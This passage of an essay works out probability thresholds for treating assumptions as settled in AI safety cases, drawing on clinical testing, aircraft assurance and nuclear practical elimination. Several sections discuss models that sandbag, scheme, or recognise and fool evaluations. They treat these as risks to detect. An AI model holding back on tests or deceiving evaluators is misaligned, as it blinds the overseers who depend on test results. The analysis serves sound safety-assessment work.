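| Release without the test | b | −L | (1 − d) × b − d × L |
| Test, and release only if the model passes | b − c | −c | (1 − d) × b − c |

Releasing without the test is better than testing first only when d × L is less than c, that is, when

d < c/L.

With c = 0.05 and L = 1,000, the doubt must be below 0.00005, which is twenty times stricter than the threshold of 0.001 that applied when the only alternative was to hold back. With L = 1,000,000, it must be below 0.00000005. The gain b doesn't affect these thresholds because, if the assumption is true, the developer gets b with or without the test. A perfect test raises the standard whenever c is less than b × L/(b + L). This limit is just under b when L is large, so even a test that uses up half the gain from release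 raises the standard.

If the doubt is above 1 − c/b, which is 0.95 here, the test isn't worth its cost and the developer should hold back the release without running it. Pauker and Kassirer described the same three zones for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980): withhold treatment, test, or treat without testing. An assumption is practically certain in Locke's sense only in the zone where the developer should release without testing. The reviewer in the previous section was in the testing zone.

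The standard rises when the test becomes available, even though the possible disaster stays the same. This supports the argument in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes* (Anderson and Hawthorne, 2019) that two ideas philosophers often combine don't fit together well. The first is that a gap between a person's evidence and certainty can affect what she should do, and the second is that knowledge gets harder as the stakes rise. Russell (2017), in *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher*, finds their argument convincing. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, likewise thinks that long odds matter rather than high stakes, and that people often lose knowledge when they could trivially check before acting. In his example, Anisa wins $50 if she picks one of two sentences and correctly says whether it is true. One is "two plus two is four" and the other says that the Battle of Agincourt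 was in 1415, as she has read in a book. She loses nothing by picking the first sentence, and doing so removes the risk. This makes c zero in the formula, so any doubt about Agincourt matters, however small, although she can lose only $50.

Authors can therefore lower the standard by leaving out an option, without changing the evidence. Weatherson lists a missing option among ten ways a decision table can misrepresent a situation. A reviewer should look for missing cautious alternatives as well as missing tests. Suppose the developer could release the model to a few customers first, which would give up a tenth of the gain but avoid nine tenths of the loss. With b = 1 and L = 1,000, full release is then better only if the doubt is below about 0.00011, a limit about nine times stricter than before.

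Real tests make mistakes. Let s be the chance that the test catches a false assumption and f the chance of a false alarm when the assumption is true. Assuming the developer obeys the result, Böttcher and Felder's threshold becomes

d < (c + f × b)/(s × L + f × b).

If the test catches 80% of false assumptions and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the doubt must be below about 0.000125. This limit is less strict than with a perfect test, but eight times stricter than with no test.

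The formula also shows when to stop testing. Suppose the doubt starts at 0.001. If the model passes one such test, the doubt falls to about 0.0002, so a second test is still worth running. A second pass lowers it to about 0.00004, and the developer can stop. But this works only if the second test doesn't miss the same models as the first. Böttcher and Felder assume, as is usual, that test results are independent, but concede that they may be correlated in practice. This is a serious worry for the effort assumption, because a model that can fool one test for holding back can perhaps fool another.

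Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* finds a further problem with the standard formula, which treats every test as pass or fail. Many tests return a score, and the best cut-off depends on how much doubt there was before the test. Ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. A developer whose test returns a score should therefore choose the cut-off for the decision at hand before concluding that the test isn't worth running.

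### When the doubt is only a range

Assessors can rarely put an exact number on their doubt. Suppose b = 1, L = 1,000 and a perfect test costs 0.05, and assessors agree only that the doubt about the effort assumption lies between 0.00001 and 0.0002. The whole range is below 0.001, so release is better than holding back. But part of the range is above the strictest threshold, 0.00005, so on some credible estimates the developer should run the test before release. The developer therefore may not treat the assumption as settled for a release without the test.

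A reviewer could instead take an average. If she thinks the bottom of the range is nine times as likely as the top, her average doubt is 0.000029, and she would skip the test. But her weights are themselves guesses, and another reviewer may not share them. Wrongly skipping the test is also the larger mistake. It loses 0.15 on average if the doubt is really 0.0002, while running the test unnecessarily loses 0.04 if the doubt is really 0.00001.

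Requiring the whole range to lie below the threshold is therefore a sensible rule when the alternative is a test that takes few resources. The developer loses more under this rule when the only alternative is to hold back, since it may give up all of b because of one pessimistic estimate. In that case, assessors have good reason to try to narrow the range before they decide.

The same caution applies to the other quantities, and the strictest threshold comes from the largest credible L and the smallest credible b and c. If L could be anywhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000, the threshold for skipping the test is 0.00000005, the value at L = 1,000,000. Uncertainty about the loss then affects the threshold far more than uncertainty about the cost of the test.

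### Does the test defeat its purpose?

The previous section raised the objection that a reviewer must include a doubt in her calculation to learn that she may leave it out. *Belief and cognitive limitations* (2015) makes a related argument against philosophers who think that people with limited minds need all-or-nothing beliefs to reason at all. It concludes that treating statements as true doesn't solve the problem.

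Treating an assumption as settled saves very little work in a single use. In an example from *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, someone who rules out that a match will take place in Los Angeles avoids multiplying 0.04 by 0.1 and adding the result to a total. But the reviewer needs only a rough upper bound on the probability, and many people can use the same bound afterwards.

Suppose a team spends a week establishing that the probability of being wrong about a network configuration is below 0.0001. Over the next year, its members make fifty decisions that depend on the configuration. One member is choosing a diagram for an appendix, where a check would take a minute and a mistake would waste an hour. Checking is worthwhile only if the probability of being wrong is above 1/60, or about 0.017. That is more than a hundred times the team's bound, so she can quickly see that she doesn't need to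 check. Settling assumptions also saves more work when there are more of them. Twenty assumptions that may each be true or false have over a million combinations, and settling ten of them leaves 1,024.

How much work people save by treating something as settled depends on what they settle. Staffel argued in 2019 that one shortcut that uses beliefs to update credences is as hard to compute as the exact method. *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* proposes an easier shortcut, which relies on beliefs about how statements affect each other's probability. For example, a reviewer might treat it as settled that the format of the test logs has no bearing on whether the model was trying. She could then leave the format out of every calculation about the model's effort.

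The reply fails for a decision that comes up only once and has a threshold close to the bound. The decision to release is often like this. A bound of 0.0001 is useless if the threshold is 0.00005, and tightening it may not help anyone else, so the reviewer might as well include the doubt in the calculation. The reply works much better for the hundreds of smaller decisions that engineers make before a release.

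It also assumes that people notice when a decision is unusual. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, argue that belief is a default way of reasoning. As Wimmer (2021) explains it, a person drops the default and goes back to her credence when the consequences of a mistake are salient. This would spare her from calculating in ordinary cases, but consequences can be serious without being salient. The engineer who chose the diagram may not know that the board will use it to decide which servers need guarding. The bound should therefore appear next to the assumption wherever anyone reuses the assumption, so that the next user can compare the bound with her own threshold.

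### Whose gains and losses count

The formula comes from medicine, where the patient who benefits from a drug usually suffers its side effects too. An AI developer, however, can collect the profit from a release while other people bear most of the damage. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion. If the effort assumption is false, the average damage would be $1,000 billion, but the developer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion. The developer can tolerate a 1/11 (about 0.09) probability that the assumption is false if it counts only its own money, but only about 0.001 if it counts everyone's losses.

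Counting the whole profit as b also distorts the standard, though less in this example. Part of the profit may come from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar product elsewhere. If only half of it is a gain to society, the limit falls to 0.0005. But customers usually benefit from a product by more than they pay for it, and a model that protects hospitals may benefit people who never pay for it. Counting everyone's gains can therefore either relax or tighten the standard.

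Once a test is available, the profit no longer enters the threshold as b, but it can still enter as part of c. The developer may say that a month's delay costs $100 million in lost revenue, but if most customers would wait, the public might lose only $5 million. Using the developer's figure instead of the public's would then make the standard twenty times laxer.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses lets large gains for some people outweigh deaths among others. Each affected group could instead apply its own threshold. But for people who gain nothing from the release, b is zero and so is the threshold. If they had a veto, nobody could release anything that carried even a slight risk to them.

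A possible compromise is to give some losses extra weight. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weigh the harms of a treatment more or less heavily than the harms of the disease. A regulator could likewise multiply losses by ten when they fall on people who get nothing from the release. If b = 1 and a loss of 1,000 falls entirely on such people, the limit on doubt drops from about 0.001 to 0.0001. No calculation can show that ten is the right number. Even in medicine, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine the threshold, which varies with the weight that individual doctors and patients give to risks and benefits.

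The developer shouldn't choose these weights alone, because it gains from every choice that lowers the standard. A safety case should list b, L and c, whose gains and losses they include, and who estimated them. A board or regulator can then replace the developer's figures with its own and check whether the assumption still qualifies.

### Catastrophic losses and losses without an agreed value

Fantl and McGrath imagine a bet that pays one euro if today is Tuesday and ends the world if it isn't. If the end of the world counts as an infinite L, the threshold is zero and no assumption with any doubt can qualify. The formula is then not useful, because it treats a doubt of one in a trillion the same as a doubt of one half. It also gives no answer if holding back might end the world too.

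A finite but very large L is easier to handle. It may require the doubt about an assumption to be lower than anyone can show it to be, in which case the safety case should leave the assumption unsettled and account for that doubt throughout the argument. Another option is to change the decision. Restricting who may use the model, or keeping the ability to withdraw it quickly, may reduce L enough for the existing evidence to suffice. These measures reduce L only if they would work even if the assumption were false.

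Sometimes nobody can estimate L, even roughly. Weatherson gives the example of someone planning a large party for the Super Bowl, American football's championship game, and considering the possibility that none of the league's 32 teams wins it. The party would be a disaster if the league had cancelled the game, but a triumph if a new team had joined and won. The planner can't put a value on the possibility without knowing the relative probabilities of these outcomes. The possibility that the model was holding back raises the same problem, since the model might be hiding a trivial skill or a dangerous one. Assessors can split the possibility into more specific ones and estimate each, but some of those estimates may still be little better than guesses.

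They can also solve the formula for the value of L at which the decision changes. If the doubt is at most 0.0001 and a perfect test costs 0.05 times the gain from release, skipping the test is right as long as L is below 0.05/0.0001, or 500 times the gain. People who disagree about whether the loss would be 10,000 or 10 million times the gain can still agree that the developer should run the test.

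Another way is to set a limit on the chance of catastrophe without putting a price on it. Suppose the limit is the illustrative one in ten million per year from the first section, and the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if the effort assumption is false. The probability that the assumption is false must then be below one in ten thousand, and at that level this assumption alone would use up the whole limit. People may find it easier to agree on such a limit than on the value of a thousand lives. But the limit doesn't reflect how cheaply the risk could be reduced further, so a developer that meets it should still run any test that costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

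## Showing that an assumption meets the standard

An author has to show that the doubt about an assumption is below the relevant threshold worked out above, such as 0.001, or 0.00005 where a cheap test is available. Engineers mostly do this with tests, calculations and reasoned argument, none of which can reduce the doubt indefinitely.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. Statisticians usually rule out every value of p for which the chance of a clean run is below 5%. Solving

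(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, and a bound of 0.001 takes about 3,000 trials. In the grid example, the event to count is a successful attack, and 200 attempts without one put the model's success rate below about 0.015.

| Bound on the failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99.99% confidence |
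|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 920 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 9,200 |
| 0.00005 | 60,000 | 184,000 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.99% only triples the number of trials needed, whereas making the upper bound on the rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

The bound's 95% confidence level means that if the rate were 0.001 or more, 3,000 clean trials in a row would happen at most 5% of the time. This is not a credence in the assumption, because the probability that the rate is that high also depends on how likely that was before the tests. Suppose a reviewer considers only two possible rates, zero and 0.001. If she thought them equally likely at the start, 3,000 clean trials reduce the probability of the higher rate to about 0.05. If she was 90% sure of the higher rate, they reduce it only to about 0.31.

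Few assumptions claim only that a rate is low. For example, "The model will not give anyone working attack code" covers every conversation during the release, so even a failure rate of 0.001 per conversation gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 conversations. As the first section explained, failed attacks are no evidence for the effort assumption.

AI tests often violate the rule's conditions too. Testers may produce 3,000 prompts by varying 30 templates. If the model responds the same way to all variants of a template, they have run only about 30 independent trials, and the bound is 0.1. Attackers search for prompts that work rather than picking them at random. Developers may fix the failures they find and rerun the same prompts, which makes a clean run weak evidence about prompts nobody tried. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

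Aircraft makers have the same problem with a much stricter target. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of a type, which means a rate of about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running at once.

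Regulators can certify aircraft anyway because engineers know how the software works and have checked it against its specification, so they already have good reason to think it contains no critical faults. If assessors start out 95% confident that there are none, then after n hours without a failure, another 10n hours will probably pass without a critical one. The first approval also needs to cover only the first few months and the first few aircraft, after which flying experience adds to the evidence. Under these conditions, Bloomfield and Rushby think 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

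An AI developer can't easily copy this. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) warns that it may be infeasible to find such reasons for systems that use machine learning, because they lack the structure and design that would provide them. Nearly all the evidence must then come from tests, and a few thousand successful trials justify claiming a failure rate of about 0.001, but not one much lower.

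### The chance that the argument is wrong

Calculations can produce far smaller probabilities than tests can. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why nobody should take them at face value. If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. The reader has to add the risk from the possibility that the argument is flawed, as we did in the first section for doubt about a top claim.

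Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is 0.001, and the risk is 0.01 if there is a flaw. The overall risk is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the analysts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. Ord and colleagues use 0.001 for both unknown quantities in their own example and get one in a million.

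Some evidence supports the figure of 0.001 for the probability of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They treat this as a lower bound, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Simple slips also happen, even with lives at stake. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations. For risk analysts, Ord and colleagues think one error per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable estimate.

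An influential paper put the risk that the particle collider RHIC would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. There was in fact a flaw, which nobody noticed until RHIC had been running for five years. The argument relied on the fact that the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind. But nobody would be around to make observations on a planet that had been destroyed, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny.

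An argument can fail even when its calculations are right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8. A very small probability therefore shouldn't convince a reviewer by itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking about the danger of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no one can be that sure of having made no mistake.

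When a risk estimate is moderate, an unknown flaw might just as well mean the true risk is lower as higher. But an estimate below one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so practically any correction raises it. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Because there is no plausible way it could, they say, not dropping the pencil is just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take reports' figures at face value, the estimate in their example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

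The same limit applies to assumptions, and it is often tighter, because an assumption is much more likely to be false when the argument for it fails than a catastrophe is to happen when the argument against it fails. Suppose a developer wants to treat as settled that it released the same model it tested. An engineer compares cryptographic fingerprints of the two files. Fingerprints of different files practically never match by accident, but she may have compared the wrong files. If the chance of that is 0.001, and one such mistake in ten hides a real mismatch, then this kind of mistake leaves a 0.0001 chance that the assumption is false. Better cryptography wouldn't reduce that chance, but having a second engineer repeat the comparison from scratch might.

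With figures like these, a single argument that nobody has independently repeated can rarely justify putting the probability that an assumption is false much below one in ten thousand. Even a flaw rate of 0.001 looks optimistic for a new kind of argument written by a company that wants to release its product.

### Searching for defeaters

Quantifying unknown flaws doesn't help anyone find them. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for flaws part of writing the case. It aims for indefeasibility, a standard that Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes from philosophers' work on knowledge. He retells Bertrand Russell's example of Alice, who sees a clock showing two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The stopped clock is a defeater because learning about it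 would take away her reason for the belief. An indefeasible case has no defeaters left or, more realistically, none that anyone can imagine.

Anyone who doubts a step in the argument records the doubt against that step. The doubt is then restated as a specific claim, such as "the scoring program misses some successful attacks", and checked against evidence. The step counts as unsupported until the doubt is resolved. If the claim proves true, the developers must change the argument or the system, unless they can show that the flaw is insignificant. If it proves false, they keep the claim and its refutation on file so that later reviewers can see that the doubt has been answered.

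Rushby separates weaknesses of degree, which he calls graduated defeaters, from defects that make evidence worthless, which he calls noetic defeaters. Authors can manage graduated defeaters but have to eliminate noetic ones. Incomplete test coverage is a graduated defeater, because tests never cover everything but more tests narrow the gap. If the scoring program is faulty, no number of tests will help, so the defeater is noetic. In the grid example, the possibility that the model was holding back is a noetic defeater for the 200 failed attacks, so the developer can't answer it with another 2,000.

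Evidence can also agree with a claim without supporting it. To detect this, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War. For a claim C and evidence E, it is

log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)].

The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. For the effort assumption, the 200 failures score zero or slightly less. A model passes the imperfect test from the previous section with a probability of 0.95 if it is trying and 0.2 if it is holding back. The ratio of these probabilities is 4.75, so a pass scores log₁₀(4.75), or about 0.68. The calculation is useful even with rough numbers, because it makes assessors ask how likely the same evidence would be if they were wrong.

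Repeating a successful test soon adds little evidence. Suppose that, after 3,000 trials without a failure, a reviewer is 99% sure that another 1,000 of the same kind would also pass. If they do, her credence in the claim can rise by a factor of at most 1/0.99, or about 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, which usually means evidence of a different kind.

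Those writing the safety case may accept a remaining doubt as residual if they show that its probability, combined with its worst consequences, is below a threshold of concern. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into four grades. A significant risk is above the threshold on its own, and the developers must eliminate or mitigate it. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. In their example, ten might be acceptable but not a hundred. A group of minor risks is manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. Risks are negligible if even many of the same kind would stay below it together.

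Rushby addresses the worry that a defeater has escaped notice by treating the absence of such defeaters as a claim that needs its own evidence. To support the claim that it has identified all hazards, for example, a team could show that it diligently followed a method with a good record. This gives reviewers something to judge, though it doesn't reduce the doubt. The approach is weaker for frontier AI, because the systems are too new for any method of finding their hazards to have much of a record.

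### When the two standards disagree

Indefeasibility and practical certainty often lead to the same verdict, since both permit doubts that wouldn't change the decision. But a reviewer judges practical certainty by comparing the size of the doubt with a threshold, and indefeasibility by looking for credible information that would overturn the case.

An argument can meet the standard of indefeasibility without making its conclusion practically certain, as Rushby's account of aircraft software shows. Suppose assessors have examined an argument that the software has no faults, and can imagine nothing that would overturn it. If the evidence is also strong enough, they may accept the argument as indefeasible. Rushby suggests that their confidence in the conclusion might then be about 0.9. If they approved ten types of aircraft on this basis, they should expect one to have faulty software. A doubt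 of 0.1 clearly matters to the decision to carry passengers, so the absence of faults is not practically certain.

Regulators can still approve the aircraft, but they need more than the claim that there are no faults. In Rushby's analysis, the chance of getting through n flights without a critical failure is

P(no failure in n flights) = q + (1 − q) × (1 − f)ⁿ,

where q is the probability that the software has no faults and f is the chance of failure per flight if it has some. With q at 0.9, the result can never fall below 0.9. A record of flights without failure raises it well above that, even on the worst assumptions about f, if the record covers more than a tenth of the n flights. The doubt stays in the calculation throughout. An AI developer can't build up such a record if the first failure could be a catastrophe.

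The opposite disagreement can arise when little is at stake. An engineer choosing a network diagram for an appendix hears that somebody may have changed the settings last week, which she thinks is 1% likely. This is below the limit of about 1.7% from the previous section, so the old settings are practically certain for her purpose, even though no one has refuted a credible defeater. Under Assurance 2.0 she would have to investigate the defeater or record it as a residual doubt. Recording it would make the two verdicts agree, but would take longer than the one-minute check.

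When the stakes are high, an assumption isn't settled just because a team can't think of a defeater. The probability that the team has missed one must be low enough. A team might search for a month and refute every defeater it found, yet still have a 0.0001 chance of having missed one. If the limit on that chance is 0.000001, the team can't treat the assumption as settled.

### Practical elimination in nuclear safety

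Nuclear engineers have a rule for setting aside intolerable accidents. Designers of new plants are expected to ensure the "practical elimination" of sequences of events that would release radioactive material too early to protect people nearby, or in amounts too large for local measures to be enough. An example is the sudden failure of a large pressure vessel that damages the reactor core and breaks open the containment building. The current guidance is *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose standards most countries use in their own rules.

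Designers can demonstrate practical elimination by showing either that the sequence is physically impossible or, "with a high level of confidence", that it is extremely unlikely. The IAEA prefers a demonstration of impossibility, but says this works only in very specific cases. Such a demonstration must rest on the laws of nature and may not depend on active components, such as pumps, or on operators' actions.

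Designers who argue that an accident sequence is extremely unlikely must base the argument on engineering and on analysis of the physical processes, using probabilities only as support. Even if they meet a probability target, they must add any further safeguards that are reasonably practicable. For example, they must design the containment to withstand a core melt even if one is unlikely. The safeguards need generous margins and should be independent of one another, and as few as possible should rely on human action. Where data are too scarce to quantify the uncertainty, analysts should vary their assumptions and check that the conclusion holds. Inspection and testing continue for as long as the plant runs.

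These demands make sense given what Ord and colleagues found. Calculating the frequency of a core melt to a second decimal place doesn't protect people if the calculation is wrong, but a strong containment building still does.

An AI developer could apply the same rule to the custody assumption. A model on a computer with no network connection can't send its weights over the internet, and this is about as close to a physical impossibility as an AI safety case can get. But an employee could still carry the weights out on a drive, so the developer would need a separate argument to rule that out. Because no law of nature prevents a model from holding back in a test, the developer would have to support the effort assumption the harder way, with several independent safeguards and an understanding of why each one works.

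### How far evidence about AI can go

Some assumptions about AI systems can meet strict standards. A developer can establish which files it released, or how many copies of a model one customer may run, about as reliably as any other software company. Assumptions about a model's goals are harder to establish.

A model might have a reason to hold back if it were scheming, that is, pretending to share its developers' aims in order to gain power later. Ryan Greenblatt's *How will we update about scheming?* (2025) puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for the first AIs capable of replacing top human experts. *Scheming AIs* (2023) also gives a subjective probability of 25%, but on the condition that developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. Both figures are estimates, and neither describes a particular model on the market today. A reviewer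 can still start from 25% to work out how much evidence she would need.

Suppose she uses that figure, 0.25, as her initial probability that the model is holding back, and wants to lower it to 0.00005. The odds that it is holding back must then fall from 1:3 to about 1:20,000, so she needs evidence that is over 6,000 times as likely if the model is trying as if it isn't. Each pass on the imperfect test described above multiplies the odds that the model is trying by 4.75, so six passes would be enough if the results were independent.

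The test results probably wouldn't be independent. If one in twenty of the models that hold back can recognise and fool every test of this kind, passes can never shift the odds by a factor of more than 20, and the doubt stays above 0.016 however many tests the developer runs. To reduce it further, the developer would need evidence that such a model couldn't fake, perhaps from examining the computations inside it, and a good reason to believe that this evidence is reliable.

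Greenblatt doesn't expect the evidence to settle the question soon. He has guessed that he might lower his estimate to around 3% if findings about the models' architecture, their behaviour and experiments with deliberately misaligned models all turned out well. He thought there was perhaps a 15% chance of this. An estimate of 3% would still be 600 times the limit of 0.00005 (0.005%).

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough expert estimates. It compares AI with the Challenger launch, where the engineers who warned against launching had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper is answering an objection similar to one developers might raise, that it is unreasonable to hold up a release over made-up numbers. It also considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could block any project by claiming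 a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. This objection has little force here, because the probabilities that people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny.

Rough estimates are better at showing that an assumption fails the standard than that it meets it. If the doubt about the effort assumption is 2.5% instead of 25%, it is still 500 times a limit of 0.00005. But a developer who estimated the doubt at 0.00001, with no better evidence, could easily be too low by a factor of ten, which would put the true figure at 0.0001, above the limit.

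Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose to drop the numbers and grade the knowledge behind each claim, since a probability doesn't reveal how anyone arrived at it. Assessors mark a claim as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise as uncertain. Strong knowledge has to meet four conditions:

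- The evidence points consistently in one direction, there is enough of it, and the assessors have looked for counterevidence.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- It comes from a trusted source without conflicts of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
- The methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

If the justification for a step in an argument is uncertain, the step's conclusion is uncertain too. Hafver and colleagues illustrate this with a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. There was strong evidence that the tool did as well as human experts on the same images. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person, so the claim that the tool is as good as an inspection remains uncertain. The realism assumption in the grid example has the same weakness.

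The proposal prevents a developer from meeting the standard just by writing down a small number. But Hafver and colleagues haven't yet tested it on real cases, and it takes no account of stakes. A claim gets the same grade whether it is used to choose a diagram or a board relies on it to release a dangerous model. The proposal works better as a check on the estimate of doubt than as a replacement for it. If the knowledge behind a claim is weak, the reviewer should widen the range of doubt before comparing it with the threshold.

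Hafver and colleagues also allow authors to assume a claim without strong knowledge if they can reliably enforce it, or detect when it becomes false and respond in time. Authors may also make the case conditional on someone else controlling it. These options help with some AI assumptions. A developer can enforce a limit on the number of copies a customer runs, but it can't enforce the effort assumption and has no reliable way to detect a violation. Detection is of little use for the custody assumption because the developer can't get stolen weights back, so it has to prevent the theft.

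## Using several settled assumptions together

A developer can have good grounds for treating each of ten assumptions as settled and still not be justified in relying on all ten at once. Each assumption is slightly doubtful, and a release usually depends on all of them being true. Philosophers have discussed this problem since about 1960, mostly through two puzzles about belief.

### The lottery and the preface

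Kyburg held that people may accept a statement once it is probable enough for the stakes they face. He imagined a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose people may accept anything with a probability above 0.99. Ticket 1 has a 0.999 chance of losing, so they may accept that it will lose, and they may accept the same about every other ticket. If they may also combine accepted statements into one, they may accept that all 1,000 tickets will lose, even though they know that one will win.

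Anyone who writes a long safety case is in much the same position as the author in the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. She has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She also knows that books like hers always contain mistakes, and admits in the preface that hers surely does too. So she believes every statement and also believes that at least one is false. If the book makes 300 independent statements, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 0.05.

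The legal scholar Kevin Clermont calls the preface paradox an illusion. He argues that the author's belief in her statements reflects the limits of her knowledge, whereas her preface reports a chance of error, and that the conflict disappears once she converts that chance into a belief. This may make her consistent, but it doesn't help a reviewer, who needs to know how likely it is that at least one assumption is false.

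Kyburg denied that people who accept two statements separately must also accept them together. They may accept that ticket 1 will lose and that ticket 2 will lose, but they may accept that both will lose only if that combined statement is probable enough. The same applies to the labels from earlier sections. An assumption with a doubt of 0.0001 is acceptable for stakes up to 9,999 to 1, but ten such assumptions together may be acceptable only up to 999 to 1, because their combined doubt can reach 0.001.

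Makinson, in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, also finds the rule unreliable under uncertainty. He partly defends it as a "lossy" rule, and thinks it can be rational to hold an inconsistent set of beliefs. A reviewer can accept this if she keeps track of the loss.

### The price of keeping "and"

*The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb 2014) sets a stricter standard for belief so that people can combine their beliefs freely. A person first divides the ways things could be into separate possibilities and gives each a probability. She may then rule some out, provided that the remaining ones would together stay above one half in probability whatever she learned that was compatible with at least one of them. In the worst case, she learns that the truth is either the least probable possibility she kept or one of those she ruled out. Each possibility she keeps must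 therefore be more probable than all the excluded ones combined.

In the lottery, each of the 1,000 outcomes has a probability of 0.001. If she rules out a win for ticket 1, each outcome she keeps is no more probable than the one she excluded, so she fails the test. She can't believe that any particular ticket will lose, so the contradiction never arises. But if she had distinguished only "ticket 1 wins" from "ticket 1 loses", she could have believed that it will lose. A drawback of Leitgeb's theory is that whether a probability of 0.999 is enough for belief depends on how finely a person divides the possibilities.

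The drawback can be serious in a safety case. If a case has ten independent assumptions, each with a 0.0001 probability of being false, the probability that all ten are true is about 0.999, so a reviewer may believe them all. With 7,000 such assumptions, the probability that all are true falls just below one half, and she may no longer be allowed to believe any of them. To believe one, she would have to exclude every combination in which it is false, and these have a total probability of 0.0001. No single combination is that probable except the one in which every assumption is true. An engineer could therefore lose permission to rely on the log files because her colleagues had listed more assumptions about the power supply.

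A board also learns little from a passed test, because a probability just above one half is enough to pass but far too low for a dangerous release. Kyburg's approach suits safety cases better, because it requires the reviewer to calculate the combined probability of the assumptions.

### Multiplying credences and adding doubts

If several assumptions are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their credences. For ten assumptions with a doubt of 0.0001 each, this is 0.9999¹⁰, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.0009995.

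A reviewer who doesn't know whether they are independent can add the doubts:

total doubt ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

This holds under any kind of dependence. The sum is exact if no two assumptions can be false together. Otherwise it counts some possibilities more than once and is too high. For the ten assumptions, the sum is 0.001. The true probability that at least one is false could be as low as 0.0001, if all ten always fail together. When doubts are this small, adding them is better than using the product rule, because the result is only slightly higher and the reviewer doesn't have to defend a claim of independence.

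The earlier figures were a gain of 1 if all ten assumptions are true and a loss of 1,000 if any is false. With these figures, the board can tolerate a total doubt of about 0.001. Each assumption uses a tenth of that and reduces the expected gain from release by about 0.1, so the ten together reduce it to about zero. This leaves no room for doubt about the test report or the forecast, and an eleventh such assumption would make holding back the better choice.

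A reviewer who compared each assumption separately with the limit would miss that their combined doubt can exceed it. With a limit of 0.001, she would pass ten assumptions with a doubt of 0.0009 each, although their total doubt could reach 0.009, nine times the limit.

### Failures with a common cause

Assumptions often fail together because they depend on the same people, software or data. A case that needs all of its assumptions is then less likely to have a false one than if they failed independently, but a failure may do much more damage.

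Suppose a developer assumes that nobody can copy the model's weights and that an alarm would sound if somebody tried. Each assumption has a 0.0001 probability of being false. The loss is 100 if only one is false and 10,000 if both are, because a thief who sets off no alarm can use the weights undisturbed for months. If the assumptions fail independently, the average loss is about 0.02. If instead they can fail only together, because of one corrupt administrator, the probability that at least one is false drops from about 0.0002 to 0.0001, but the average loss rises to 1, fifty times as much. A reviewer therefore has to consider both how probable it is that assumptions fail together and how much would be lost if they did.

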